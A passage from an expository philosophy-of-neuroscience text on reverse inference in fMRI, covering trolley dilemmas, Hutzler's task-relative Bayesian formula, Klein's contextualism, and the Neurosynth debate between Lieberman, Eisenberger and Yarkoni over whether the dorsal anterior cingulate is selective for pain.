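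McGuire and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that the delay was an artefact. In several of the personal dilemmas the harm had no good justification, so nearly everyone rejected it quickly, which lowered the average time for disapproving answers. When they looked only at dilemmas with a real conflict, the delay disappeared. Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, accepted the reanalysis but argued that newer evidence supported the theory.

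The strongest of this evidence comes from three studies of patients with emotional deficits due to brain damage or dementia, who were more willing than others to approve of harming one person to save several. In one, by Koenigs and colleagues, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex approved about five times as often as the comparison group. Valdesolo and DeSteno found a similar, temporary effect when they put healthy people in a good mood. If emotion were only a side effect, removing it should not change anyone's judgment, so these findings are much harder to explain under the rule theory than the activations were. They are not decisive, because Koenigs and colleagues tested only six patients with ventromedial damage, and brain damage may impair more than emotion.

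Evidence about mental effort is mixed. If people refuse to push because they apply a rule, a distracting task might interfere with refusals as well as approvals. In a 2008 experiment, Greene and colleagues asked people to judge dilemmas while watching for the digit 5 in a moving stream of numbers. The distraction slowed approvals of harm but not refusals, as the emotional theory predicts. However, Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that the distraction did not make approvals less frequent. They also cite a study by Tinghög and colleagues of more than 1,400 people, in which neither distraction nor time pressure changed how often people approved.

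Critics have also disputed the link between the active areas and emotion. Klein (2011), in *The dual track theory of moral decision-making*, argues that every cortical area Greene and colleagues identified is active in many kinds of both cognitive and emotional tasks. Klein suggests that moral decisions instead rely on a network for self-projection, the ability to imagine oneself in other situations and points of view. Quinlan and Cohen add that the areas supposedly for emotion belong to what neuroscientists now call the default mode network. In one study they cite, activity in this network reflected how much detail people were holding in mind, not the emotional tone of the experience. Personal dilemmas could therefore activate these areas because people imagine them more vividly.

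A follow-up in the 2001 paper gives some support to this criticism. Five participants named the colours of emotional and neutral words, and the emotional words did not significantly activate any of the three emotion areas. Greene and colleagues concluded that merely reading emotional words could not explain the medial frontal activity. But the result also weakens the bridge law from emotion to these areas, although an experiment with five people could easily have missed an effect.

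### Owning and selling

Del Pinal and Nathan's other example is the endowment effect, the tendency to value things more once one owns them. In an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, people who owned a mug wanted a median of $7.12 for it. People who could choose between the mug and cash valued it at $3.12, although both groups would leave with either a mug or money. One theory is that ownership makes people notice an object's good features. Another is that people find the prospect of losing it distressing.

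In *Neural Antecedents of the Endowment Effect*, Knutson, Wimmer and colleagues (2008) tested these theories by scanning 24 people as they bought products, sold them or chose between products and cash. On average, participants would sell for 65% of the retail price but buy for only 32%. Earlier studies had linked activity in the nucleus accumbens to attraction to products, and activity in the insula to anticipated losses. The attraction theory therefore predicted more activity in the nucleus accumbens when people looked at products they were selling than when they looked at products they might buy. The loss theory predicted the same for the insula.

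Neither prediction succeeded. The nucleus accumbens was more active for preferred products, but no more so during selling than during buying. Del Pinal and Nathan write that insula activity was higher during selling, but Knutson and colleagues report that they did not find the predicted difference. However, among the 20 participants who had a preferred product to sell, those whose right insula responded more strongly to such products showed a larger endowment effect, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.39 for two measures of the effect.

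The correlation fits the loss theory, but it is modest and comes from a small group. Del Pinal and Nathan themselves call the insula "especially problematic" for reverse inference. Behavioural experiments by Kahneman and colleagues may be better evidence against the attraction theory. They found that owners of an object did not rate it as more attractive than non-owners did.

### Localism, circularity and reductionism

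Critics such as William Uttal object that reverse inference assumes localism, the view that each mental capacity has its own place in the brain, which is implausible for something as complex as moral judgment. Del Pinal and Nathan reply that a reverse inference needs a location only for one important sub-process, such as negative emotion, and not for moral judgment as a whole. This avoids the most implausible assumption, but the sub-process still needs a reasonably distinctive location. Klein's evidence suggests that the areas Greene and colleagues identified are not distinctive enough to emotion.

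Van Orden and Paap argue that using activation to choose between theories is circular. To learn which region goes with a process, researchers must assume that some task engages the process. If they then find the region active in a similar task, they have only repeated their assumption. Del Pinal and Nathan answer that researchers can establish bridge laws with simple tasks unrelated to the dispute. For example, they can frighten people with pictures and then look for the same activity during moral dilemmas.

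This avoids the circularity but creates a new problem, because fear of a picture may not activate the same regions as distress at an imagined killing. Using a simple task that differs more from the disputed one makes the argument less circular, but also more dependent on the assumption that the process activates the same region in both. The experiment with emotional words illustrates this risk.

One objection is that using scans to test psychological theories is reductionist, because it replaces psychology with neuroscience. Del Pinal and Nathan distinguish laws that redefine a psychological concept in neural terms from laws that associate the two. Reverse inference needs only an association, so both competing theories remain psychological, just as a doctor can use a fever to choose between two diagnoses without defining either illness as a fever. This reply succeeds because likelihoods require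 only that a process make activation more or less probable.

### The consistency fallacy

Page (2006), in *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?*, objects that cognitive theories often make no necessary predictions about brain activity, so scans should not be used to choose between them. Bridge laws are meant to supply these predictions. Coltheart (2013), in *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?*, accepts that such additions could work if they are plausible, but warns against what he calls the "consistency fallacy". This is the mistake of treating results that are consistent with a theory as support for it, without showing that other possible results would have been inconsistent.

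The likelihood ratio supports a milder version of this requirement. In the earlier example, the probability of activation was 0.6 under M and 0.4 under M*, so the probability of no activation was 0.4 under M and 0.6 under M*. An inactive region would therefore have favoured M* by 1.5 to 1. In general, activation can favour M only if a lack of activation would have favoured M*. The lack of activation must be less probable under M than under M*, but it does not have to contradict M.

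A failed prediction can also be more informative than a successful one. Suppose a region is active 95% of the time when a task engages m and 5% of the time otherwise. If the task is certain to engage m under M but only 50% likely to under M*, activation favours M by only 1.9 to 1, while inactivity favours M* by 10 to 1.

Coltheart's warning applies to both of Del Pinal and Nathan's examples. Knutson and colleagues concluded that their findings supported the loss theory even though the insula prediction had failed. A successful prediction could not have supported the theory if the failed one does not count against it. In a 2004 study by Greene and colleagues, activity in an area they associated with emotion predicted approval of harming one person to save others, which is roughly the opposite of what the emotional theory suggests. They replied that this did not necessarily undermine their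 account. Quinlan and Cohen regard such replies as after-the-fact explanations that make the theory impossible to refute. That seems too harsh on the theory as a whole, because the patient studies could have contradicted it. But activity in that area is weak evidence for the theory if its supporters can accept either result.

### Choosing between theories by dissociation

*Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (Henson, 2006) proposes a method that does not require knowing what any brain region does. Researchers compare two conditions that differ in some process according to one theory but not according to another. If the conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of brain activity, the result favours the first theory.

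The example comes from recognition memory. People who recognise a word sometimes remember the moment they studied it and sometimes just know that they have seen it. Single-process theories hold that remembering and knowing differ only in the strength of the memory, while dual-process theories hold that people use two kinds of memory, recollection and familiarity. When Henson and colleagues scanned people making these judgments, part of the posterior cingulate was more active for remembered words, and part of the right frontal lobe was more active for words that people just knew. A single process that varied only in strength would not easily produce this pattern.

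Two brain maps can look different just because an area missed the statistical threshold in one condition by chance. Henson therefore requires a statistical test showing that the difference between the conditions varies from region to region. A single process could still produce this result if it raised activity in one region and lowered it in another. To rule this out, Henson also requires both regions to change in the same direction from baseline in at least one of the conditions. In the memory experiment, both regions were more active for recognised words than for new ones.

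The method assumes that a process does not move to different regions between conditions within an experiment. This assumption is weaker than selectivity, but the conclusion still depends on which theories are being considered. In a later experiment, the right frontal area was most active when people were unsure of their answers, whether they judged a word old or new. This suggested that the area was involved in checking decisions rather than in memory. A theory with one memory process and a separate checking process could explain both experiments. In *What Has (Neuro)psychology Told Us About the Mind (So Far)?* (2006), a reply to Coltheart, Henson accepts this but notes that it is a new theory, which further experiments can test. Henson argues that single experiments rarely settle a dispute in psychology, whether they measure brain activity or behaviour.

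The trolley results may not meet Henson's standard. Greene and colleagues cite evidence that areas for working memory become less active during emotional processing, so a single process might have raised activity in some areas and lowered it in others. Even a clear dissociation would not decide between the emotional theory and the rule theory. On both theories, considering pushing the man involves something that considering diverting the trolley does not, so both allow for different patterns of activity. To find out whether that difference is an emotion or a rule, researchers need reverse inference to work out what the active regions do.

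## Restricting the comparison to one kind of task

How selective a brain region seems depends on which tasks researchers count. The left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, is active both when people read words and when they look at faces, so its activity is poor evidence of reading when researchers count experiments of every kind. But if an experiment's participants saw only words, the region's response to faces hardly matters. Task-relative inference therefore takes every probability from experiments that used one kind of task.

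### Hutzler's formula

The psychologist Florian Hutzler, in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se* (2014), defends reverse inference by making every term in Bayes' theorem depend on the task. Del Pinal and Nathan write out the revised formula, which in the notation used so far becomes:

P(COG | ACT, TASK) = P(ACT | COG, TASK) × P(COG | TASK) / [P(ACT | COG, TASK) × P(COG | TASK) + P(ACT | not COG, TASK) × P(not COG | TASK)]

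Poldrack had said in 2006 that the prior depends on the task. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience*, a paper on brain imaging in marketing research, revises only the prior. Hutzler also revises the likelihoods, so the false-alarm rate becomes the probability of activation when people perform this kind of task without engaging the process.

Hutzler's example is the fusiform gyrus. Suppose people see written words, the region becomes active, and researchers want to know whether the task engaged the mental lexicon, a person's store of known words. With the original formula, the region's response to faces weakens the inference. Hutzler's formula excludes that response, because looking at words does not involve perceiving faces.

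Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the region is active in 60% of experiments that engage the lexicon, 60% of those that involve faces and 10% of those that involve neither. Suppose also that faces appear in 40% of all the experiments that do not engage the lexicon. The false-alarm rate across all tasks is then:

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3

The Bayes factor for the lexicon is 0.6/0.3, or 2. Among word tasks, which contain no faces, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1 and the Bayes factor rises to 6. The factor rises because faces are no longer a rival explanation for the region's activity, though the region itself behaves as before.

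### Changing the prior and changing the likelihoods

Suppose that 20% of all tasks engage the lexicon, compared with 50% of word tasks. In the other half of the word tasks, people might only compare the shapes of letters. If the region is active, the posterior depends on which terms the researcher has made relative to the task:

| Prior | Likelihoods | Bayes factor | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
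| All tasks (0.2) | All tasks | 2 | 0.33 |
| Word tasks (0.5) | All tasks | 2 | 0.67 |
| All tasks (0.2) | Word tasks | 6 | 0.60 |
| Word tasks (0.5) | Word tasks | 6 | 0.86 |

Revising only the prior doubles the posterior without making the scan more informative. The extra confidence comes from knowing what the participants were doing, which doesn't require a scanner. Revising the likelihoods does make the scan more informative, which is why Hutzler's proposal answers the selectivity objection in a way that Poldrack's remark about priors did not.

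The two rows that combine figures from different sets of tasks are also inconsistent. A researcher who uses the prior for word tasks has assumed that the participants were looking at words, but the all-task false-alarm rate still includes experiments on faces. Del Pinal and Nathan likewise complain that critics have overlooked how the task affects the false-alarm rate.

Restricting the comparison to one kind of task does not always help. It rules out some rival explanations of the activation but gives more weight to those that remain. Chauhan, McCook and White (2024) studied the visual word form area, a part of the left fusiform region that responds strongly to writing. They described earlier evidence that it responds more to words people attend to than to words they ignore. Close attention to letters might therefore activate the area even when people aren't reading them. If this raised the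 false-alarm rate among word tasks to 0.5, the Bayes factor would be only 1.2, lower than the Bayes factor for all tasks.

The method also needs tasks that engage the process only some of the time. If every word task engaged the lexicon, P(COG | TASK) would be 1, and so would the posterior, whether or not the region became active. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* raises the related worry that inferring a process from activity within a single study may merely identify the task that produced the activity, and recommends inference across studies instead. A defender of Hutzler can avoid the problem by comparing versions of a task that differ in whether they engage the process, such as reading words and judging the shapes of their letters.

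### The cost in data

A narrower class of tasks contains fewer experiments. Suppose that researchers have results from 1,000 experiments that engaged the lexicon and 1,000 that did not, with activation in 600 and 300 of them. The Bayes factor is 2, and an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 2.2. Suppose that only 40 of these experiments used word tasks:

| | Lexicon engaged | Lexicon not engaged |
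|---|---|---|
| Activation | 12 | 2 |
| No activation | 8 | 18 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

The rates are 0.6 and 0.1, so the estimated Bayes factor is 6. To find its interval, take the natural logarithm of 6, which is 1.79. The standard error of this logarithm is approximately:

√(1/12 − 1/20 + 1/2 − 1/20) = 0.70

An interval of 1.96 standard errors in each direction, converted back, runs from 1.5 to 23. With a prior of 0.5, the corresponding posteriors are 0.61 and 0.96. The data are therefore compatible with anything from what Jeffreys would call weak evidence to what he would call strong evidence. The interval also includes a Bayes factor of 2, in which case restricting the tasks would have gained nothing.

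Most of the uncertainty comes from having only two false alarms. One false alarm instead of two would have doubled the estimate to 12, and four would have halved it to 3. The method works best when false alarms are rare in the narrower class, but rare events are hard to estimate from a few experiments. With 100 experiments in each column and the same rates, the interval would still run from 3.3 to 11.

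Experiments on one kind of task may also provide less information than the same number of independent experiments. Del Pinal and Nathan criticise Poldrack's count of language experiments because BrainMap did not show which experiments repeated the same task, and repetitions are not independent evidence of how selective a region is. The objection is stronger for a narrow class, whose members are similar by design. If 10 of the 20 experiments without the lexicon came from one laboratory that used the same word list and instructions, the true interval would be wider than the calculated one.

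Researchers can also start from the rates for all tasks and adjust them using the word experiments. For instance, if they give the all-task rates as much weight as 20 experiments in each column, the estimated hit rate remains 24/40, or 0.6, while the false-alarm rate becomes 8/40, or 0.2. The Bayes factor is then 3. This estimate is more stable than the 6 from the word experiments alone, but the weight depends on a judgment about how closely other tasks resemble this one.

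### Poldrack's reply

Poldrack had reviewed Hutzler's paper for another journal before it appeared online, and he responded to the published version in a blog post, *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* (Poldrack, 2013). He accepts the analysis and notes that his article with Wagner had already made the same point about the left prefrontal cortex. He also objects to the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", which reviewers had begun using to criticise papers.

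Poldrack objects that Hutzler's case differs from how researchers normally use reverse inference. They seldom have earlier data from very similar tasks, and they almost always use the inference when they do not know what to expect. He therefore thinks that the paper's title is overstated and that the paper supports his own position, since it shows that the method works only in special cases.

The punishment study by de Quervain and colleagues fits this description. They interpreted activity in the dorsal striatum using earlier experiments on money, cocaine and nicotine, not on punishment games. Hutzler's formula would have required a figure for how often the striatum was active in punishment games that people did not find satisfying, and no such figure existed.

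The reply limits the method's scope but does not refute it, because a formula can be correct even if researchers seldom have the numbers to put into it. Researchers can also collect the missing data. For example, a team studying revenge could add a version of the game in which players plan an equally consequential action that nobody would enjoy. Activity in that version would help the team estimate the false-alarm rate for the task.

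Task-relative inference is most reliable for familiar tasks, because researchers have the most data about them, but they often already know which processes those tasks engage. They would most like help from a scan when a task is new and data are scarce. The method is therefore most useful when a new experiment varies a well-studied task and researchers want to know whether the variation engages a particular process.

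### Reading *Harry Potter* in a scanner

An experiment on fantasy fiction shows how hard the method can be to apply. Hsu, Jacobs and colleagues (2015), in *The Magical Activation of Left Amygdala when Reading Harry Potter*, scanned 23 native German speakers who had read at least one of the novels. Of the 120 short passages, 20 described magical events, such as a loaf of bread slicing itself, and 20 were controls without magic. The researchers matched the two sets for length, sentence structure, familiarity of the words and how emotional earlier readers had found them. Each passage appeared for 14 seconds, and each participant read half of the passages in German and half in English.

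The left amygdala was more active during the magical passages. Twenty other people rated the magical passages as more surprising than the control passages (4.1 to 3.2 on a seven-point scale) and slightly more enjoyable (4.4 to 4.1). Hsu and colleagues tentatively concluded that the activity reflected surprise and pleasure. They acknowledged the problem of reverse inference and mentioned a rival explanation, that the amygdala had responded only because magic stands out.

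They wanted to use Hutzler's procedure to calculate how much confidence their inference deserved, but could not. The calculation requires a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for the task, and finding these requires the results of every study in a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments). None of the relevant meta-analyses gave complete results for the studies they included. Most reported only the activations found when a process was supposedly at work, which left the false-alarm rate unknown. Data on natural reading, as opposed to reading single words, were also scarce.

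Hsu and colleagues nevertheless argued that an inference based on similar tasks probably has more predictive value, because its hit rate is higher. This does not follow, because predictive value depends on the hit rate relative to the false-alarm rate. If restricting the tasks raised the hit rate from 0.6 to 0.8 but the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.4, the Bayes factor would fall from 6 to 2. In this experiment, restricting the comparison to reading rules out smells and photographs of faces as causes of amygdala activity. But it does not help to determine whether the activity reflects pleasure or the tendency of unusual events to stand out, because magical passages differ from ordinary ones in both respects.

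The same experiment is relevant to Hutzler's example. The magical passages also produced more activity in a part of the left fusiform gyrus that included the visual word form area. The two kinds of passage had similar numbers of letters and words, so Hsu and colleagues attributed the difference to attention. If they were right, activity in this area can vary considerably even when everybody is reading. Such activity may be good evidence that a task involved written words but poor evidence of what readers were doing with them.

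A study of physicists raises the further difficulty of knowing when a process is absent. In *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021) asked 25 physicists to judge statements about nature. Some statements invited a naive idea that leads to the wrong answer, and others invited the same idea where it leads to the right one. In physics, accuracy was 81% when the naive idea was misleading and 96% when it was not, and the misleading statements took 0.6 seconds longer to judge. Those statements also produced more activity in frontal areas that researchers associate with inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a tempting response. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues concluded that physicists may still have to suppress naive ideas, and they defended the inference by conditioning on the task.

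Earlier experiments with similar tasks had found activity in much the same areas when students overcame naive ideas about electric circuits or falling objects. But the researchers in those experiments also interpreted the activity as a sign of inhibition. Their results show how often the task activates the areas, P(ACT | TASK), not how often the areas are active during the task when people do or do not suppress an idea. To estimate those rates, researchers need a sign of inhibition that does not come from the scan. For example, they could use a behavioural test to see whether suppressing an idea makes it harder to use immediately afterwards. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues cite a finding of this kind for arithmetic problems.

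### Pairs of tasks and activations

Calzavarini and Cevolani group Del Pinal and Nathan with Hutzler because both accounts make reverse inference relative to the task. Del Pinal and Nathan share Hutzler's motivation but doubt that his formula can represent a realistic experiment. Their example, which concerns the amygdala and the trolley dilemmas, is partly hypothetical because Greene and colleagues did not report amygdala activity in 2001.

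The neuroscientist Elizabeth Phelps warned that amygdala activity need not indicate fear. The region also responds to the intensity of smells, sexually arousing images, the trustworthiness of faces, faces of other races, biological motion and sharp contours. Others have proposed that its main function is to process anything new or emotionally striking. Del Pinal and Nathan reply that most of these alternatives are irrelevant to the trolley dilemmas. Participants read about pushing a man off a bridge and about diverting a trolley with a switch. Neither scenario presents a smell or a photograph of a face, so smells and faces cannot explain why one dilemma activates the amygdala more than the other.

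This argument uses results from two tasks. The amygdala is active in the pushing dilemma and inactive in the switch dilemma, relative to control scenarios. Del Pinal and Nathan argue that Hutzler's formula cannot include both results, because a researcher would have to condition on two different tasks and on the region's being both active and inactive. They propose to treat each piece of evidence as a pair, consisting of a task and what the region did during it. The quantity to calculate is then:

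P(COG | ⟨pushing, ACT⟩ and ⟨switch, no ACT⟩)

Suppose there are two explanations for amygdala activity. If it reflects distress, which only the pushing dilemma causes, the amygdala is active in 60% of experiments on pushing and 10% of experiments on the switch. If it reflects novelty, and both dilemmas are equally novel, the amygdala is active 60% of the time in each. Activity in the pushing dilemma does not favour either explanation, since both give it a probability of 0.6. Assuming that the two results are independent under each explanation, the pair of results has these probabilities:

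P(both results | distress) = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

P(both results | novelty) = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

The evidence now favours distress by 2.25 to 1. The ratio could be higher, because an amygdala that responds to one novel dilemma will probably respond to another. If so, a difference between the tasks is even less likely under the novelty explanation.

The amendment mainly improves the notation. Since activation is already a difference between two conditions, a researcher could treat "pushing compared with the switch" as a single task and use Hutzler's formula without contradiction. But pairs are clearer when an experiment has several control conditions, and they show which result came from which task.

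The more important question is whether the control task removes the rival explanations. The philosopher John Bickle suggested to Del Pinal and Nathan that the pushing dilemma might be more novel than the other dilemma after all, because people are rarely asked to use someone as a means of saving others. They answer that novelty depends mainly on the concrete details of a scene, which are unusual in both dilemmas. Their stronger answer is that once the task has narrowed the rivals to a few, researchers can test those directly, for example by writing more and less novel versions of each dilemma.

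Other rival processes may still occur when their usual stimulus is absent, because participants can imagine it. A participant who reads about pushing a man off a bridge may picture his face or the movement of his body, even though neither is on the screen. Del Pinal and Nathan admit that nobody can calculate a meaningful probability of fear in this case, so their argument supports more optimism than Phelps allows but does not establish how much more.

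Some tasks rule out far fewer rival explanations. Del Pinal and Nathan criticise a study in which undecided voters watched videos of American presidential candidates. The researchers took greater amygdala activity during videos of Mitt Romney as a sign of anxiety or a similar emotion. Del Pinal and Nathan object that Romney might have been less familiar or more attractive than the other candidates. The task did not rule out either explanation, but the researchers could have tested both with videos of handsome men, some famous and some unknown.

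### Which tasks count as alike

Every task belongs to many classes. In *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*, Klein notes that the same task might count as reading the word "dog", reading a word in an alphabetic script, or reading. Each description gives a different set of earlier experiments and possibly a different Bayes factor. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem.

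Psychological theories often disagree about which description is right. One of Klein's examples is a dispute over the fusiform face area, which is more active when people look at faces than when they look at houses. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues took this as evidence that faces have a specialised system, and so that the two tasks engage different processes. Alumit Ishai and colleagues thought that people recognise faces and houses by the same distributed process, which works somewhat differently for each. The same difference in activity therefore seemed to support both theories. A similar dispute concerns how people process the grammar of a second language. Extra frontal activity could mean that the brain represents the two languages differently, or that it uses the same circuits less efficiently for the second.

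This is a problem when task-relative inference is meant to settle a disagreement, because two sides that disagree about which tasks are alike will calculate different likelihoods from the same database. An anonymous reviewer raised a version of this objection with Del Pinal and Nathan, who accept that some disagreement is inevitable. They recommend considering a wide range of processes that might activate the region, then choosing tasks and controls that can distinguish between them. This is good advice for designing an experiment, but it does not help someone interpreting a published result.

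Flexible classes also make it easy for researchers to choose the one that gives the strongest result. Suppose a region's true Bayes factor is 2 for every kind of task, and a researcher tries ten separate classes with 20 experiments in each column. By chance, the highest of the ten estimates will typically be about 3.6. Reporting only that class would make weak evidence look moderate. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the class before they look at the activations, or by reporting the Bayes factor for several reasonable classes so that readers can see whether the evidence is strong under only one description of the task.

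Researchers have to group tasks by their instructions and materials, by behaviour, or by activity elsewhere in the brain. If they grouped tasks by whether they activated the region in question, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate would both approach 1 among the tasks that did, and the region's activity would no longer distinguish those tasks from one another.

### Functions that vary with context

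Klein goes further than Hutzler and argues that a region's function itself depends on the context. The pistons in many diesel trucks normally compress fuel and air to drive the truck forward. When the driver uses the engine brake, the same pistons compress air to slow it down. Which of these functions a piston performs depends on the ignition and the timing of the valves, so nobody could discover it by watching the piston alone. Klein suggests that researchers should assign functions to brain regions in the same way, and reason as follows:

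1. In context C, the function of region R is F.
2. R is active in a new context.
3. The new context is an instance of C.
4. Therefore, the function of R in the new context is F.

Unlike the schema Poldrack criticised, this argument is valid. Its weak points are the claims that R has function F throughout context C and that the new context is an instance of C. Klein thinks reverse inference is seldom convincing in practice because researchers have been careless about specifying contexts. The philosopher Daniel Burnston defends a similar view, known as contextualism, about the functions of brain areas.

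Conditioning a probability on the task does not imply that the region's function changes. A smoke alarm does the same thing in a kitchen as in a warehouse, but its sound is better evidence of a dangerous fire in the warehouse, where cooking doesn't set it off. Hutzler's calculation is the same whether a brain region always does the same thing, like the alarm, or does different things, like the piston, because it uses only how often activation accompanies the process. The conclusion of Klein's argument, by contrast, is that the region performs a certain function.

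The two approaches also differ when a region does several things within one kind of task. Suppose the left fusiform gyrus sometimes helps identify words during reading and sometimes responds to increased attention. Hutzler's formula can still give a probability that the task engaged the lexicon, though the Bayes factor may be low. Klein's argument fails unless researchers divide reading into narrower contexts, so that the region has one function in each. They then face the same shortage of data as before.

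Cathy Price and Karl Friston propose the opposite remedy, which is to describe the region's function broadly enough to cover every task that activates it. The left fusiform region is active when people name colours, make decisions about objects or read Braille, so they suggest that its function is to integrate perception with movement. Jack, Passarelli and Boyatzis (2023), in *When fixing problems kills personal development*, likewise argue that reverse inferences can be valid if researchers describe the functions of brain areas broadly enough, and recommend comparing very different tasks to find those functions. Klein objects that most of the cortex integrates perception with movement, and that almost all psychological theories are compatible with this happening during reading. Describing a function more broadly makes the inference safer but less useful for choosing between theories.

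Klein's view also changes what it means for two tasks to be alike. He says that, strictly, the context of a region is the network of other regions working with it, and the task is only a rough guide to that network. Two tasks with different names may engage the same network, while one task may engage different networks in different people. Researchers can check their assumptions by comparing activity across many experiments. Lenartowicz and colleagues did this for four supposed components of cognitive control: choosing a response, inhibiting a response, switching between tasks and holding information in working memory. A classifier could distinguish most of them by their brain activity but had more difficulty with task switching. Klein takes this as a reason to suspect that task switching may not be a distinct mental process. If so, more experiments on task switching would make the estimates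 more precise without showing which process they concern.

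## Estimating the probabilities from databases of brain-imaging studies

Poldrack estimated the selectivity of Broca's area from experiments that people had classified by hand for BrainMap. In 2011 Tal Yarkoni and colleagues released Neurosynth, which classifies and counts studies automatically. It covers far more studies than Poldrack had, and gives such an estimate for hundreds of terms at any point in the brain. In 2015 two neuroscientists used these estimates to claim that a much-disputed region is selective for pain, and Yarkoni led the objections.

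### From words and coordinates to probabilities

Brain-imaging articles usually include tables of the coordinates in a standard brain where activity changed. Neurosynth's software extracts these coordinates and records which terms each article uses often (originally, more than once per thousand words). In December 2022, the database contained 507,891 coordinates from 14,371 studies, with 1,334 terms, according to *Heart failure decouples the precuneus in interaction with social cognition*, a study that used it.

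To analyse a term such as "pain", the software divides the studies into those that use the term and those that do not. For each voxel, one of the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain, it then calculates the share of each group that reported activation there. If use of the term is a reasonably good indicator that a study involved the process, the share among studies that use it estimates the likelihood, P(ACT | COG), and the share among the other studies estimates the false-alarm rate, P(ACT | not COG).

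For example, suppose that a region is active in 10.8% of all studies, in 30% of those that mention pain and in 15% of those that mention memory. Yarkoni (2015), in *Still not selective*, reports that "pain" occurs in about 3.5% of the studies in the database and "memory" in about 16%. The false-alarm rates are then:

Pain: (0.108 − 0.035 × 0.30) / 0.965 = 0.101

Memory: (0.108 − 0.16 × 0.15) / 0.84 = 0.100

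The Bayes factor is 3.0 for pain and 1.5 for memory. Neurosynth's default prior is 0.5 for every term, which gives a posterior of 0.75 for pain and 0.60 for memory.

These priors are unrealistic, because if each of 1,334 terms had a probability of 0.5, the average article would use 667 of them. Yarkoni and colleagues chose 0.5 as the default so that users could compare common terms with rare ones. With that prior, a posterior probability of 0.75 just restates a Bayes factor of 3. Neurosynth's website used to label its maps of these comparisons "reverse inference maps", but Calzavarini and Cevolani note that it now uses "association tests", which is a safer name.

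### The claim that the anterior cingulate is selective for pain

The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, just above the fibres that join the two halves of the brain. Researchers have disagreed about whether it handles pain, emotion, the control of thought, conflict between competing responses, or salience (the tendency of an event to stand out). In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) blamed this disagreement on a reliance on forward inference.

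Lieberman and Eisenberger used Neurosynth, which contained 10,903 studies in June 2015, and began with 21 terms in four groups: pain, executive control, conflict and salience. Studies that used any of these terms tended to report at least some activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC). But when they compared studies with and without each term, only "pain", "painful" and "noxious" were linked to activity across most of the region.

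They then chose eight evenly spaced points along the middle of the dACC and one term from each group: "pain" (410 studies), "executive" (531), "conflict" (246) and "salience" (222). At each point they compared the terms' z-scores, which measure how far a result is from the value expected by chance, in standard errors. They counted z-scores above 3.1 as significant. "Pain" was significant at seven of the eight points, "conflict" at one, and the other two terms at none. The highest z-score for "pain" in the dACC was 11.98, while the highest for "executive" anywhere in the brain was 6.67.

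Lieberman and Eisenberger also ranked every psychological term in the database. "Pain" ranked first at six of the eight points and second, after "clinically", at another. At the remaining point, "chronic pain" ranked first, though "pain" was not in the top 20. They concluded that pain is the best psychological description of what the dACC does.

Lieberman and Eisenberger suggested that earlier researchers may have mislabelled the supplementary motor area as the dACC, which lies just below it, because studies that mention the "dACC" report activity most reliably in the supplementary motor area. Yarkoni (2015), in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, answered that this is a forward inference of the kind they had just criticised. When he compared studies with and without the term "dACC", the difference was well inside the dACC. Yarkoni admitted that he had mislabelled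 the region in 2011, but added that Lieberman and Eisenberger had done the same in an influential 2003 study of social exclusion. That study took activity it placed in the dACC as a sign that rejection and physical pain share a mechanism. Neurosynth shows no significant link with pain at the coordinates the study reported.

### Confidence in an effect and the size of the effect

Yarkoni's main statistical objection was to the use of z-scores. A z-score rises with the difference that a term makes to the rate of activation, but also with the number of studies that use the term. The following figures come from the standard test for a difference between two proportions, applied to three invented terms in a database of 10,903 studies:

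| Studies using the term | Active with the term | Active without it | Bayes factor | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 | 30% | 10% | 3.0 | 12.8 |
| 50 | 30% | 10% | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 1,744 | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 6.2 |

Activation is equally good evidence for the first two terms, but their z-scores differ greatly. Activation is only half as informative about the third term as about the second, yet the third has a higher z-score. As Yarkoni put it, one cannot tell from a z-score of 12.4 for pain whether the probability of pain given activation is closer to 95% or to 25%.

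Lieberman and Eisenberger chose z-scores over posteriors because small samples inflate posteriors more. If a region is active in 5% of all studies, and 20 studies use a term unrelated to it, the chance that four or more of the 20 report activation there is about 1.6%. Four would give a Bayes factor of 4 and a default posterior of 0.80, so about 16 in a thousand such terms would reach 0.80 by chance.

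The instability of posteriors for rare terms weakens one of Yarkoni's counterexamples. Yarkoni ranked terms by their default posteriors and found that other terms often ranked above "pain". At one point in the dACC the top terms were "experiencing" (86%), "pain" (82%) and "empathic" (81%). At a point further forward they were "dysregulation" (84%), "heat" (83%) and "happy faces" (82%). It is hard to believe that happy faces are among the best explanations of activity there. Yarkoni accepts that posteriors for rare terms are unstable, but recommends withholding judgment about them until more data exist rather than using z-scores, which do not measure the size of an effect however few studies there are. An estimated Bayes factor with a confidence interval would show both the size of the effect and its uncertainty.

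The mistake probably matters less for the comparison of four terms than for the claim that pain is the best of all the terms. More studies used "executive" than "pain", so the number of studies cannot explain why pain had the higher z-score. "Conflict" and "salience" were each used in little more than half as many studies as "pain", but that would lower a z-score by only about a quarter. Activation in the dACC is therefore probably better evidence for the word "pain" than for the other three.

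In a reply on Lieberman's blog, which Yarkoni quotes, Lieberman and Eisenberger wrote that they wanted to know whether the database contained enough evidence to support reverse inferences from the dACC, and had never meant to compare effect sizes. But a reverse inference needs more than proof that a link exists. With enough studies, a region active in 11% of pain studies and 10% of others could reach an arbitrarily high z-score, yet its activation would provide almost no evidence about whether a new task was painful.

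### Rivals left out of the comparison

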